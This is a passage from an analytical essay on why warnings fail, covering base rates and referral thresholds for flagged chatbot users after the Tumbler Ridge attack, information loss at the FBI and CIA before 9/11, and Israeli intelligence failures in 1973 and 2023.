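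People react in much the same way to cases of violence. When psychiatrists and members of the public are told that a psychiatric patient later attacked someone, both groups rate the earlier danger as higher. Members of the public are also more likely to call the therapist negligent, though psychiatrists generally are not. A jury hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits would already know about the eight deaths when it read the messages from June.

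Telling people about hindsight bias does not discernibly reduce it, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an investigator could mix Van Rootselaar's June messages with those of a hundred other users OpenAI flagged at the time, remove the names, and give the set to experienced reviewers who hadn't read about the case. If most of them picked her out, OpenAI could not fairly blame noise. But if they also picked out thirty others, the warning was much less clear than it looks now.

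Hindsight is a weaker defence for a company whose own staff raised the alarm at the time. The employees who reportedly urged management to call the Canadian police formed that view without knowing what would happen. However, they described it to the *Wall Street Journal* after the attack, and memories can change. In another study that Fischhoff described, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An email from June 2025 would therefore be much better evidence of how worried staff were than an interview in February 2026.

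### Eight attackers among a thousand accounts

Human reviewers face the same low base rate as the software that flags accounts for them. Suppose they read 50,000 accounts, and 10 of those users will go on to attack someone. If the reviewers mark 80 per cent of the future attackers as threats and wrongly mark 2 per cent of everyone else, they will mark 8 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. About 0.8 per cent of the accounts they mark will belong to attackers.

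Even reviewers this reliable mark far more harmless users than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Before the review, the odds that any particular user was an attacker were 1 to 4,999. Reviewers mark 80 per cent of attackers and 2 per cent of harmless users, so a mark multiplies the odds by 40. The new odds are 40 to 4,999, or about 1 to 125, so a marked user is still almost certainly harmless, even though the mark is strong evidence.

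Catching more attackers would barely raise the share of marked accounts that are real threats. Even if the reviewers caught all 10, that share would be only 1 per cent. It would help far more if they wrongly marked one harmless user in a thousand instead of one in fifty, because about 58 marked accounts would then include 8 attackers, or 14 per cent.

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human judgement, treats people's ability to tell real threats from false ones and the amount of evidence they require before acting as separate things. A manager can change the evidence requirement overnight with a memo. Suppose a looser rule lets the reviewers catch 9 of the 10 attackers instead of 8, but makes them wrongly mark 5 per cent of other users, which is 1,500 more harmless people than before. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the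 company needs better evidence, more skilful reviewers or more time for each case.

After an attack, people nearly always push for a looser rule, because the missed case is known by name and has victims, while most of the extra 1,500 people will never know that a memo affected them.

### How likely is likely enough?

A 0.8 per cent chance may or may not justify calling the police. It depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

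Let p be the probability that a threat is real. If the company refers the user, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has sent police to a harmless person, at a cost of C_false. If it does not refer the user, there is a probability of p that it has missed a real attacker, at a cost of C_miss. Each C is the extra cost of the error compared with the correct decision in the same situation, so C_miss is the difference between missing an attacker and referring that attacker. Referring costs less on average when

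(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss). Dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule, which is to refer when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Two hypothetical managers, Dana and Luis, must decide whether to refer the 1,008 marked accounts. They agree that 8 belong to attackers and that nobody can tell which 8, so each account has about a 0.8 per cent chance of belonging to an attacker. Dana thinks a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold for referring an account is therefore a chance of 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent, and she would refer all of them. Luis thinks a miss is only 100 times as bad, which puts his threshold at 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so he would refer none.

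If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, referring everyone causes about 1,000 units. Referring no one causes 8 misses, which Dana counts as 4,000 units and Luis as 800. Each would switch sides at the point where one miss counts as much as about 125 false alarms.

Dana and Luis agree on the evidence. Even if they reread every message, hired a psychiatrist and agreed on what each user probably intends, they would still make opposite decisions. To settle their disagreement, they would have to discuss how many unnecessary police visits they would accept to prevent one attack. That is a hard question of values because some visits are a polite conversation on a doorstep and others end with a frightened teenager or an innocent man in jail.

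People rarely say whether they disagree about how likely a threat is or about how many false alarms are acceptable. Dana is likely to call Luis complacent and Luis to call Dana alarmist, as though one of them had misread the messages. Written criteria don't necessarily help, since a word such as OpenAI's "credible" doesn't specify a probability. Asking each person to estimate the probability of a real threat, and the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, would show fairly quickly whether they disagree about the user or about values, even if the estimates were rough.

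Some disagreements that seem to be about values are about facts, though. Suppose Luis agrees with Dana that an attack is 500 times as bad as a false alarm but thinks the police would prevent only one attack in five. Failing to refer an attacker is then about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because four attacks in five would happen anyway, so his threshold for referring someone goes back up to 1 per cent. Evidence about what police do with referrals could change his mind.

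The rule also explains why a low probability did not justify doing nothing in 1941. Stark's office agreed that an attack on Hawaii was possible but did not expect one. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the different attacks had relatively low probabilities but serious enough consequences for their kind of analysis to have been useful to decision-makers. The probability needed to justify acting also depends on the action. Sending every available plane on long patrols would have used up fuel and exhausted the crews, so only a fairly high probability of attack would have justified it. Almost any suspicion would have justified Tyler telephoning a superior to ask about the radar sighting.

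This model is too simple to run a trust and safety team with. It treats the 1,008 accounts as identical, which is why Dana refers everyone and Luis no one. In practice, some cases look much worse than others. If reviewers could pick out 100 accounts containing 5 of the 8 attackers, the probability in that group would be 5 per cent, and both managers would refer all 100. They would disagree only about the other 908, where the probability is about 0.3 per cent. The bar for referral should also be lower for a credible plan to kill thirty people than for a threat to punch a supervisor.

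The example also assumes that someone knows there are 10 attackers, which no company does. If there were 20, about 1.6 per cent of the marked accounts would be real threats, and Luis would refer all the marked accounts. If there were 5, the share would be 0.4 per cent. Nobody could tell these situations apart by reading the accounts more carefully. Some apparent disagreements about a user are probably disagreements about how common attackers are.

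A reviewer can also wait for more information before referring or closing a case. The analyst in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* has the same option, but the attack may come first. If an AI company leaves an account open, it may learn whether the user is serious, but the user may also get more help from the chatbot.

Police capacity may be the most serious omission, because the rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful. The first few referrals in a week might take up an officer's spare afternoon, but the thousandth would take officers away from other emergencies, and repeated false alarms could make the police trust the company less. If the police could investigate only 50 of the 1,008 accounts and chose them at random, they would probably miss all eight attackers. If they chose the 50 from the 100 worst-looking accounts, they could expect to reach two or three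 of the attackers.

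## How warnings lose content as they are passed on

A reviewer who spots a real threat still has to get someone else to act on it. The reviewer writes a note, a colleague condenses it, and a manager may decide after reading only the condensed version. The best-documented example of how warnings can lose content as they are passed on comes from the months before 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States.

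By late August 2001, one section of FBI headquarters had information on three cases related to the September 11 attacks, but nobody connected them. The cases were a memo from Phoenix about aviation students, the arrest of a suspicious flight student near Minneapolis, and a search for two al-Qaeda suspects who had entered the country. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, covers all three. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, follows the FBI's part almost email by email. Both use invented first names for most of the employees.

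### The Phoenix memo

In a memo dated 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI counterterrorism agent in Phoenix, described an "inordinate number" of people of interest to the FBI who were studying aviation in Arizona. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools, build contacts with them, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and look into getting the students' visa records. Williams knew of no specific plot, and he marked the memo "routine". He worried about someone planting a bomb or tampering with an aircraft, rather than about suicide pilots.

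The Phoenix office took 17 days to load the memo into the FBI's computer system. Williams had addressed it to eight people by name, but the system alerted people only if someone assigned them the work. Because of its case number, the memo went to a general queue, where a clerk assigned it to Ellen, an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit. Ellen thought it belonged to the bin Laden unit next door. An analyst there asked for a week and then agreed to take it on. On 7 August Ellen closed the assignment with the comment "no action at this time, will reconvene on this issue". She could have had it transferred, but her unit chief wanted assignments closed promptly and she knew the research would be slow.

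The bin Laden analyst stuck a to-do list on her copy of the memo. She also emailed the memo to a colleague in a field office, saying it might be interesting, and the colleague took it as background reading and didn't reply. Her boss didn't see the memo, but heard a brief description and agreed she should do some research first. More urgent threats then arrived, and she had not returned to the memo by 11 September.

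Williams had also sent the memo to New York, the FBI's centre of expertise on bin Laden, because he wanted specialists to test his theory. One agent there read it and thought the theory was wrong. But the New York copy was marked for information only and the recommendations were addressed to headquarters, so the agent never told Williams.

Only three of the eight people Williams had named read the memo before the attacks, and no supervisor at headquarters did. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the two analysts had followed normal FBI practice, and blamed that practice more than the people involved. The memo contained nothing about the plot or the hijackers, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a lost warning of 9/11. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that acting on the memo promptly would have uncovered the plot, but thought that doing so might have led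 the FBI to take its next case involving a flight student more seriously.

### Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop

A flight school near Minneapolis reported that student, Zacarias Moussaoui, to the FBI on 15 August. He had no pilot's licence, had paid more than $8,000 in cash and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Agents arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted time in the country. He refused to let them search his belongings, including a laptop. Henry, the agent on the case and a pilot, wrote a 26-page report concluding that Moussaoui was preparing a terrorist act involving an airliner.

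Headquarters didn't think there were grounds for an ordinary criminal search warrant. To get a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act instead, the FBI had to show that Moussaoui was probably an agent of a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. French officials had linked him to Ibn Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya. Minneapolis argued that Khattab was an associate of bin Laden, but headquarters replied that the connection was too loose.

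On 25 August Henry sent a formal request, which cut his 26 pages to six. Martin, the supervisor handling it at headquarters, then edited the six pages. The changes appear in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), a later release of the same review:

| Minneapolis's version | Martin's version |
|---|---|
| Moussaoui was "preparing himself to fight" | He and a friend "train together in defensive tactics" |
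| A man quoted by the French called him "the dangerous one" | The man "described him as being dangerous" |
| He had "no convincing explanation" for large sums of money | He "would not explain" the money |
| A CIA employee's statement that Khattab was an associate of bin Laden | Removed, to be added back later |

Gary, Henry's supervisor, objected to all four changes. Martin added words to address Gary's objection about money but kept his own wording in the first two rows. He said he was tightening the text for its new readers. He also said that he and Robin, the analyst working with him, planned to write a better section on the foreign power once a lawyer approved the approach. Robin said the original was too "inflammatory". These are ordinary editorial reasons and each edit looks small, but most of the edits made Moussaoui sound a little less alarming, and Martin already doubted the case.

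Martin consulted four FBI lawyers in turn. He briefed the last three orally and gave them none of the paperwork. One of them, Susan, did not know that Minneapolis had written a long report. Nobody invited Minneapolis to the last meeting, with the head of the legal unit, Spike Bowman. All three said the evidence of a link to a foreign power was too weak. They might well have said the same after reading the long report, because it didn't establish the link either, and Susan later said that reading it would not have changed her advice.

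The Phoenix memo might have made more difference. Robin had printed it on 22 August, after a search for Khattab's name, but did not show it to anyone and later couldn't remember reading it. Susan recalled asking whether the FBI had any sign that someone was sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told it did not. Martin did not remember the question, and Robin said it never came up. Susan and another lawyer said that if they had seen the memo, they would have taken the case to the Justice Department's specialists. Bowman thought the memo would have made no difference. The chief of Martin's unit, who oversaw the Moussaoui request, was one of the eight people Williams had named on the memo, but he hadn't seen it.

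Even less of Henry's report reached anyone higher up. The unit chief spent about 20 seconds telling the section chief, Michael Rolince, that Minneapolis might phone to complain about a warrant. Rolince got 10 to 15 such warnings a week. On 4 September headquarters sent a summary of the facts to six other agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the 9/11 Commission, the summary left out Henry's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane, but included the FAA's comment that Middle Easterners often trained at American flight schools. Henry's supervisor sent him to the local FAA office to fill in what was missing. The FAA does not seem to have acted on the information.

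### Two men in Los Angeles

The CIA had known about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi for more than a year and a half when they boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon.

In January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda suspects meet in Kuala Lumpur and learned that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States. Someone drafted a message to tell the FBI, but a CIA supervisor stopped an agent from sending the FBI information on one of the hijackers, according to Voice of America's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks*. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted that a CIA cable nevertheless recorded that the visa details had gone to the FBI. Anyone at the CIA who read that cable would have thought the FBI had been told.

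The suspects flew to Bangkok and disappeared. On 14 January the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking them, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was. In March a cable from Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the unit opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, and nobody acted on it.

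In January 2001 an informant identified a man in a photograph from the Kuala Lumpur meeting as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole* three months earlier. This gave much more reason to suspect Mihdhar, who had been at the same meeting. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI's *Cole* investigators could not see.

On 11 June an FBI analyst, Jane, and a CIA analyst, Dave, showed some of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to those investigators in New York. The investigators asked why someone had followed and photographed these men, and where the rest of the pictures were. Jane had reports from the National Security Agency (NSA) that tied Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility the investigators knew from an earlier case. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she did not mention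 them. Dave knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and the identification of Khallad. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew anything. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, went back through the files that summer because a colleague had asked her to do it in her free time. She found the Los Angeles cable on 21 August and learned the next day that Mihdhar had re-entered the country. Jane then asked the New York office to find him. In her email she asked it to start as soon as possible, but she labelled the formal request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

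One of the *Cole* investigators asked to join the search. Jane told him that "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases, didn't allow it. He wrote back, "Someday someone will die." The 9/11 Commission concluded that Jane had misunderstood the rules, that the NSA had approved passing on its information, and that the investigator could have joined the search. The Commission also concluded that the FBI could have held both men on immigration grounds or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that detaining them might have derailed the plot. Many FBI witnesses thought instead that agents who found Mihdhar could only have followed him onto the plane.

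### Why the content disappears

March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for people drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions without the evidence. The recipient can't easily check the conclusion and has to trust the person who drew it, which gives that person a good deal of power. Every large organisation needs this, since no president or chief executive could read everything. But it does harm when a decision depends on a detail that someone lower in the organisation left out.

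President Bush's intelligence briefing of 6 August 2001 included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The next day, a larger group of officials received a version with the same title that left out the reference to hijackings, the reported surveillance of buildings in New York and the threat phoned in to an embassy. The version for wider circulation usually contained less, to protect sources. As a result, its readers were warned of an attack but had little idea what to look for.

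Reassuring claims lose their caveats in the same way. The briefing also mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden, and Bush remembered finding this heartening. The CIA had only repeated what the FBI told it, and the 9/11 Commission wrote that "no one looked behind the curtain".

People are also reluctant to pass on bad news. Rosen and Tesser (1970), in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, had students tell a fellow student about an important phone call. Some believed the call brought good news and others believed it brought bad news. Those with bad news were less likely to pass on the whole message and more often mentioned the call without saying that the news was bad, even though they had not caused it and had no reason to expect blame for it.

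A student with a message for a stranger is only a rough model of an employee with a warning for a boss, and the evidence from 2001 is mixed. Henry and Gary were not reluctant. When Martin complained that their wording would get people "spun up", Gary answered that that was the intent. The acting head of the Minneapolis office fits the theory better. He recalled telling the unit chief that Martin was hindering the case, though the chief denied hearing any complaint. After Bowman turned the request down, the acting head thanked Martin by email for his "continued support", and he never called Rolince. But he was new to terrorism cases and may have deferred to headquarters for that reason.

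Access rules did more damage, partly because people thought the rules were stricter than they were. On the night of Moussaoui's arrest, Gary phoned the duty prosecutor about a criminal warrant. He wasn't sure what he was allowed to share from an intelligence case, so he described a vague hypothetical. The prosecutor later said he had thought there was enough for a warrant and would have sought one that evening if the FBI had asked.

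Warnings also lose content because of the way organisations divide up work. The FBI routed the Phoenix memo by case number, and the CIA official who reread the Kuala Lumpur cables in May 2001 was thinking only about South-East Asia. George Tenet, the CIA's director, had a briefing on Moussaoui on 23 August, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI. The FBI's acting director didn't hear about Moussaoui until 11 September. The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs with no doctor in charge of the patient. One answer it received about the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi was that everyone had been responsible for managing it.

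### Colin's case goes upstairs

Suppose the hypothetical Colin, who spent nine evenings telling ChatGPT about the supervisor who fired him, gets a careful reviewer named Marta. She reads everything and writes this note:

> He names the supervisor. On evening 6 he asks when the night shift changes over, which has nothing to do with his complaint letter. On evening 8 he mentions that the supervisor walks to his car alone. On evening 9 he asks about buying a rifle and says it's all for a short story, but he hasn't written any of it. He's probably venting. I think there's about a 1 in 20 chance that he tries to hurt this man, and a higher chance if he already has a gun. I can't tell whether he does. The harassment team closed another account on the same phone number in March. I don't have access to that account.

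A colleague enters the case in the company's tracking system, which has boxes to tick and a short space for a summary:

> Category: violence. Target: individual. Weapon: mentioned. Fictional framing: yes. A fired worker who is angry at an ex-supervisor asked about buying a rifle and says it's for a story. The reviewer thinks the worker is probably venting.

The ticket is accurate. The software then works out a severity label from the boxes, and the tick for fiction lowers it by one step:

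> Violence: medium

At the end of the week, a manager who has read the tickets but not the conversations writes a paragraph for an executive:

> We reviewed 14 medium-severity violence cases, mostly venting or fiction, including a former warehouse worker writing about a shooting. None showed a credible and imminent risk. We banned all 14 accounts.

| | Marta's note | Ticket | Label | Executive summary |
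|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | Colin names him | "Individual" | Gone | Gone |
| Shift change and walk to the car | Included | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The short story | Colin's claim, which Marta doubts | Colin's claim | Lowers the severity | Fact |
| Chance of an attack | About 1 in 20 | "Probably venting" | "Medium" | No credible risk |
| The other account | Included | Gone | Gone | Gone |

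The worst loss happens in the first step. The shift change and the walk to the car suggest that Colin is working out when he could find the supervisor alone, but neither detail fits any of the boxes. His excuse, the short story, does fit one, so it gets passed on further than Marta's reason for doubting it.

Marta's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of violence also matters. "Probably venting" is a fair summary of it, but would lead most readers to close the case. Dana and Luis, the managers who disagreed about how many false alarms to accept, would refer a user to the police at about 0.2 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. Both would therefore call the police if they saw Marta's estimate and believed it, but not if they read only the executive summary.

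A real company's forms may be better than these.

### Rules for handing a case over

The simplest rule is that the sender remains responsible for a case until a named person accepts it. Under this rule, Ellen could not have closed the Phoenix memo based on a conversation, and someone would still be responsible for Marta's case even if the harassment and violence teams each thought it belonged to the other. The rule has almost no effect on users' privacy because it doesn't require more people to read their messages.

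Attaching the original passages to a warning preserves its content. The manager deciding about Colin should be able to read evenings 6, 8 and 9 as he typed them, with the chatbot's replies. But Colin may also have written about his drinking or his daughter's illness on those evenings, and attaching everything would reveal this to several more employees. The company could attach only the passages Marta relied on, let the manager open the rest if necessary, and log each time someone does. The manager needs access to the rest because Marta's selection is itself a summary and may leave out something that helps Colin.

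Marta's own words and her estimate should also be passed on, in a field that nobody else can edit. A colleague who disagrees can write underneath. Martin could have added his better section on the foreign power this way without changing what witnesses had said about Moussaoui. The drawback is that the company now stores, and shows to more people, a guess that an identifiable man may try to kill someone. A leak could ruin him, and the guess will be wrong 19 times out of 20. The company should mark it clearly as one person's opinion, restrict who can search for it and set a date for deleting it.

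Linking related accounts has the most serious drawbacks. A company that did it for everyone would have to build fuller profiles of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. It would also link some accounts to the wrong person. For example, the account that the harassment team closed in March may belong to Colin's brother, who shares his phone plan. A reasonable compromise is to look for links only after a reviewer escalates a case. At first, the reviewer would see only that another flagged account exists and why a team closed it. Someone with authority over access should then decide within hours whether Marta can open it. In August 2001 the *Cole* investigator got the FBI lawyers' answer second-hand, from Jane, and it was wrong for his case. Even with these steps, linking will miss some people, as OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account.

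Finally, Marta could brief the decision-maker herself. In a fifteen-minute call, the manager could ask why she doubts the short story, and she could answer without sharing the full transcript of all nine evenings. This would expose less of Colin's private life, but there would be no record of what she disclosed unless someone took notes. A company couldn't do this for every flag, but it could require a call whenever a manager plans to reject a reviewer's recommendation to contact the police, since that is when a missing detail is most likely to matter.

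In a direct briefing, a persuasive reviewer may win a weak case. The briefing may also fail if the listener has already made up their mind about the speaker. Before Moussaoui went to the flight school, the Minneapolis counterterrorism squad had a reputation at headquarters for saying "the sky is falling".

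## Why senior decision-makers discount warnings

A complete warning can reach the right person and still have no effect. Israel has had two well-known failures of this kind, before the attacks of 6 October 1973 and 7 October 2023, and official inquiries examined both.

### The Egyptian exercise of 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel won the war but lost 2,656 people, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Its military intelligence branch had watched Egyptian troops mass along the Suez Canal and concluded that they were holding an exercise.

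The branch believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers that could hit Israeli airfields and missiles that could threaten Israeli cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the Conception". It came from excellent sources, among them Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of a former Egyptian president and an informant for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and it was true for a time. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, and the branch did not change its view.

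Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer at the army's Southern Command, which faced Egypt, wrote in reports on 1 and 3 October that he thought the exercise was a cover for a real attack. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, did not pass the reports on, because headquarters had already decided the Egyptians were only exercising. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, did not hear about the reports until months after the war.

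Zeira never saw that report, but he did hear other warnings. Yoel Ben-Porat, who ran the army's signals intelligence unit, had noticed Egyptian activity outside the area of the exercise. He told Zeira that he accepted the research staff's view but wanted to call up 100 to 150 reservists in case it was wrong. Zeira refused, saying that the task of intelligence was to "protect the nerves of the country", according to Ben-Porat's testimony (Cohen, 2014).

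Colonel Menahem Digli, who controlled a secret system for tapping Arab military communications, spent the week before the war asking Zeira to let him switch it on. Zeira refused him too, and misled officials about whether the system was running, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. Anyone who thought it was on would have been reassured when it produced no warnings.

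In late September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was ready to attack. He had come from a summit with the leaders of Egypt and Syria, and Israeli military intelligence's Jordan specialist listened to the conversation, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. On 5 October, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still told the General Staff that the chance of war was "lower than low", The Times of Israel reported.

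In April 1974, a commission under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat called for the dismissal of the army's chief of staff, the head of Southern Command, Zeira and three of Zeira's officers. It found that military intelligence had clung to the Conception after it went out of date, and had promised the government advance warning of any war without good grounds. Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the war at the University of Haifa, thinks the promise mattered most. In Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, he argues that Israel's leaders, who got about ten hours' notice, had been certain they would get at least 48, and were not arrogant or complacent.

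### The Hamas plan

Hamas and its allies killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military had held a copy of the attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", for more than a year. DW reported that Yahya Sinwar had developed the plan after becoming head of Hamas in Gaza in 2017, and that it involved a surprise attack on the Israeli division stationed around Gaza and taking hostages.

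Some officers took the plan seriously at first. Ynet reported that on 27 July 2022 Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out. Finkelman also thought that Hamas might achieve surprise by disguising an attack as a drill, as Egypt had done in 1973. From August 2022 the army had no continuous, orderly way of monitoring the plan, and All Israel News reported that a later inquiry called this period a "black hole".

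In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, noticed that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched Jericho Wall. She emailed colleagues that Hamas was preparing to start a war. A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her analysis but called the scenario imaginary and recommended waiting patiently. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman described the emails in the *New York Times* that November.

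Young Israeli conscripts, most of them women, watched the Gaza border through cameras. In the months before the 7 October 2023 attack, they reported that Hamas men were studying the fence and training to storm border posts. Survivors told journalists that officers had dismissed these reports, and some thought the officers would have listened to men. Hamas killed many of the observers in the attack and took others hostage.

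The Israeli military's own investigation, released in February 2025, found that it had grossly underestimated what Hamas could do (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). In November 2025, Israel National News reported that a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, had listed six causes: a mistaken idea of the threat from Hamas, a failure of intelligence to understand that threat and warn of it, neglect of Jericho Wall, a flawed organisational culture, a gap between the threats the army defined and its preparations for them, and poor decisions on the night before the attack. According to the official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, existing intelligence "could and should have led to an alert".

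The panel interviewed 80 officials but mostly checked 25 investigations that the army had already done (Israel Hayom, 2025). The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then dismissed several senior officers (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). He also appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to find out what had gone wrong with Jericho Wall. When Numa first spoke about this in public, he was still investigating why the army had failed to understand the plans it held (Israel National News).

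### A belief that explains each sign away

Both Israeli inquiries identified a mistaken belief as a central cause. In 2023 the belief was that Hamas was deterred and could not mount a large invasion. The colonel's reply to the analyst fits that belief well.

Decision-makers can reasonably hold a strong belief if they let the evidence against it accumulate. Suppose an intelligence chief puts the chance of war this week at 1 in 1,000 and then receives five independent signs, each three times as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. Together they multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵), which raises the chance of war to about 20 per cent. If he instead considers every report but explains away each sign as it arrives, returning to 1 in 1,000 before looking at the next, his estimate never rises above 0.3 per cent.

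Zeira had a reasonable answer to this. An exercise would explain the troops, the vehicles and the bridging equipment, so those signs were not independent, and ten of them were little more evidence of war than one. But an exercise did not explain activity outside the exercise area. Even less did it explain why the Soviet Union started flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria two days before the war.

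A manager at an AI company could make the same mistake with Colin's short story. The story explains fairly well why he asked about the rifle, but not why he asked about the real night shift.

### The lieutenant and the king

Siman-Tov was a lieutenant, the observers were conscripts, and a colonel overruled the analyst. This suggests that senior officers ignored them because they were junior.

Experiments offer some support for the idea that senior decision-makers discount warnings because they come from junior staff. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less notice of advice, apparently because they were surer of their own judgement. But these participants discounted advice in general, not specifically because a junior person gave it.

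The Israeli cases are weaker evidence than they seem that senior decision-makers discount warnings because of the warner's low rank. In 1973 Zeira turned down a colonel and the head of a large intelligence unit, and King Hussein's warning failed although he had just talked to the two men planning the war. In 2022 Finkelman was a brigadier general, and his order still had no effect. Journalists and inquiries also look for the junior person who was right, and nobody tracks down the lieutenants who predicted wars that never happened, so nobody can say how often seniors were right to overrule their juniors.

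Rank probably had more effect on whom people could reach. Ben-Porat and Digli could at least argue with Zeira in person, while a lieutenant colonel stopped Siman-Tov's reports before they left Southern Command. A frontline reviewer's position is closer to Siman-Tov's.

### Crying wolf

By October 1973 Israel's leaders had been warned of a coming war many times. The Mossad had collected 70 significant warnings from important sources and passed them on in three waves from the summer of 1972, according to *The Mossad did its part*, an article from ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute. In the spring of 1973 the army went on alert at considerable expense, and no war came. Zeira had said all along that war was unlikely, so the false alarm strengthened his credibility as well as weakening that of the warnings.

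Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter.

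The study of deaths is probably a better guide to behaviour than the survey, which records what people say they do, though areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. Neither study covers professionals who handle warnings all day. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) comes closer. It examined 112 primary care clinicians who received computerised reminders about their patients, and reported that a clinician was about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one during the same visit. This drop may come from overload more than from distrust, but a trust and safety manager with a long queue would face both.

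Trusting a source less after false alarms can be sensible. If nine in ten of a reviewer's past warnings were wrong, the manager should give the next one about a 10 per cent chance of being right. This distrust becomes fatigue when the manager stops reading the warnings, or forgets that a 10 per cent chance of a murder justifies a phone call.

The record of false alarms may also be wrong. Hamas came close to carrying out Jericho Wall at least twice, around the Passover and Independence Day holidays of 2022 and 2023, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Israeli intelligence didn't notice at the time. If an analyst had warned of an attack in April 2023, she would have been right about what Hamas was preparing, but her superiors would have counted the warning as a false alarm and trusted her less in July. Similarly, if police visit a user who then gives up his plan, the company may record the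 case as a false alarm about a harmless person.

### What acting costs the person who decides

Israel relies heavily on reservists, so a large call-up takes people out of their jobs and slows the economy. Even on the morning of 6 October 1973, after Marwan had said war would start that day, the defence minister and the chief of staff argued about how many to mobilise. Neither dismissed the warning by then, but the defence minister worried that a full call-up would make Israel look like the aggressor.

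Weighing such consequences is part of a senior person's job, but it goes wrong when the consequences for the decision-maker differ from those for everyone else. Luis, who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, has a referral threshold of about 1 per cent. But suppose he can expect a complaint after every false alarm, while only one miss in ten would be traced back to him. A miss is then only ten times as bad for his career as a false alarm, and his threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. He would turn down Colin's case, which the reviewer put at 5 per cent, although by his own values he should refer it. He may not notice that he is doing this, because it would probably feel like ordinary caution about sending police to someone's door.

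The incentive can also run the other way. After Tumbler Ridge, an executive at OpenAI has every reason to fear a miss.

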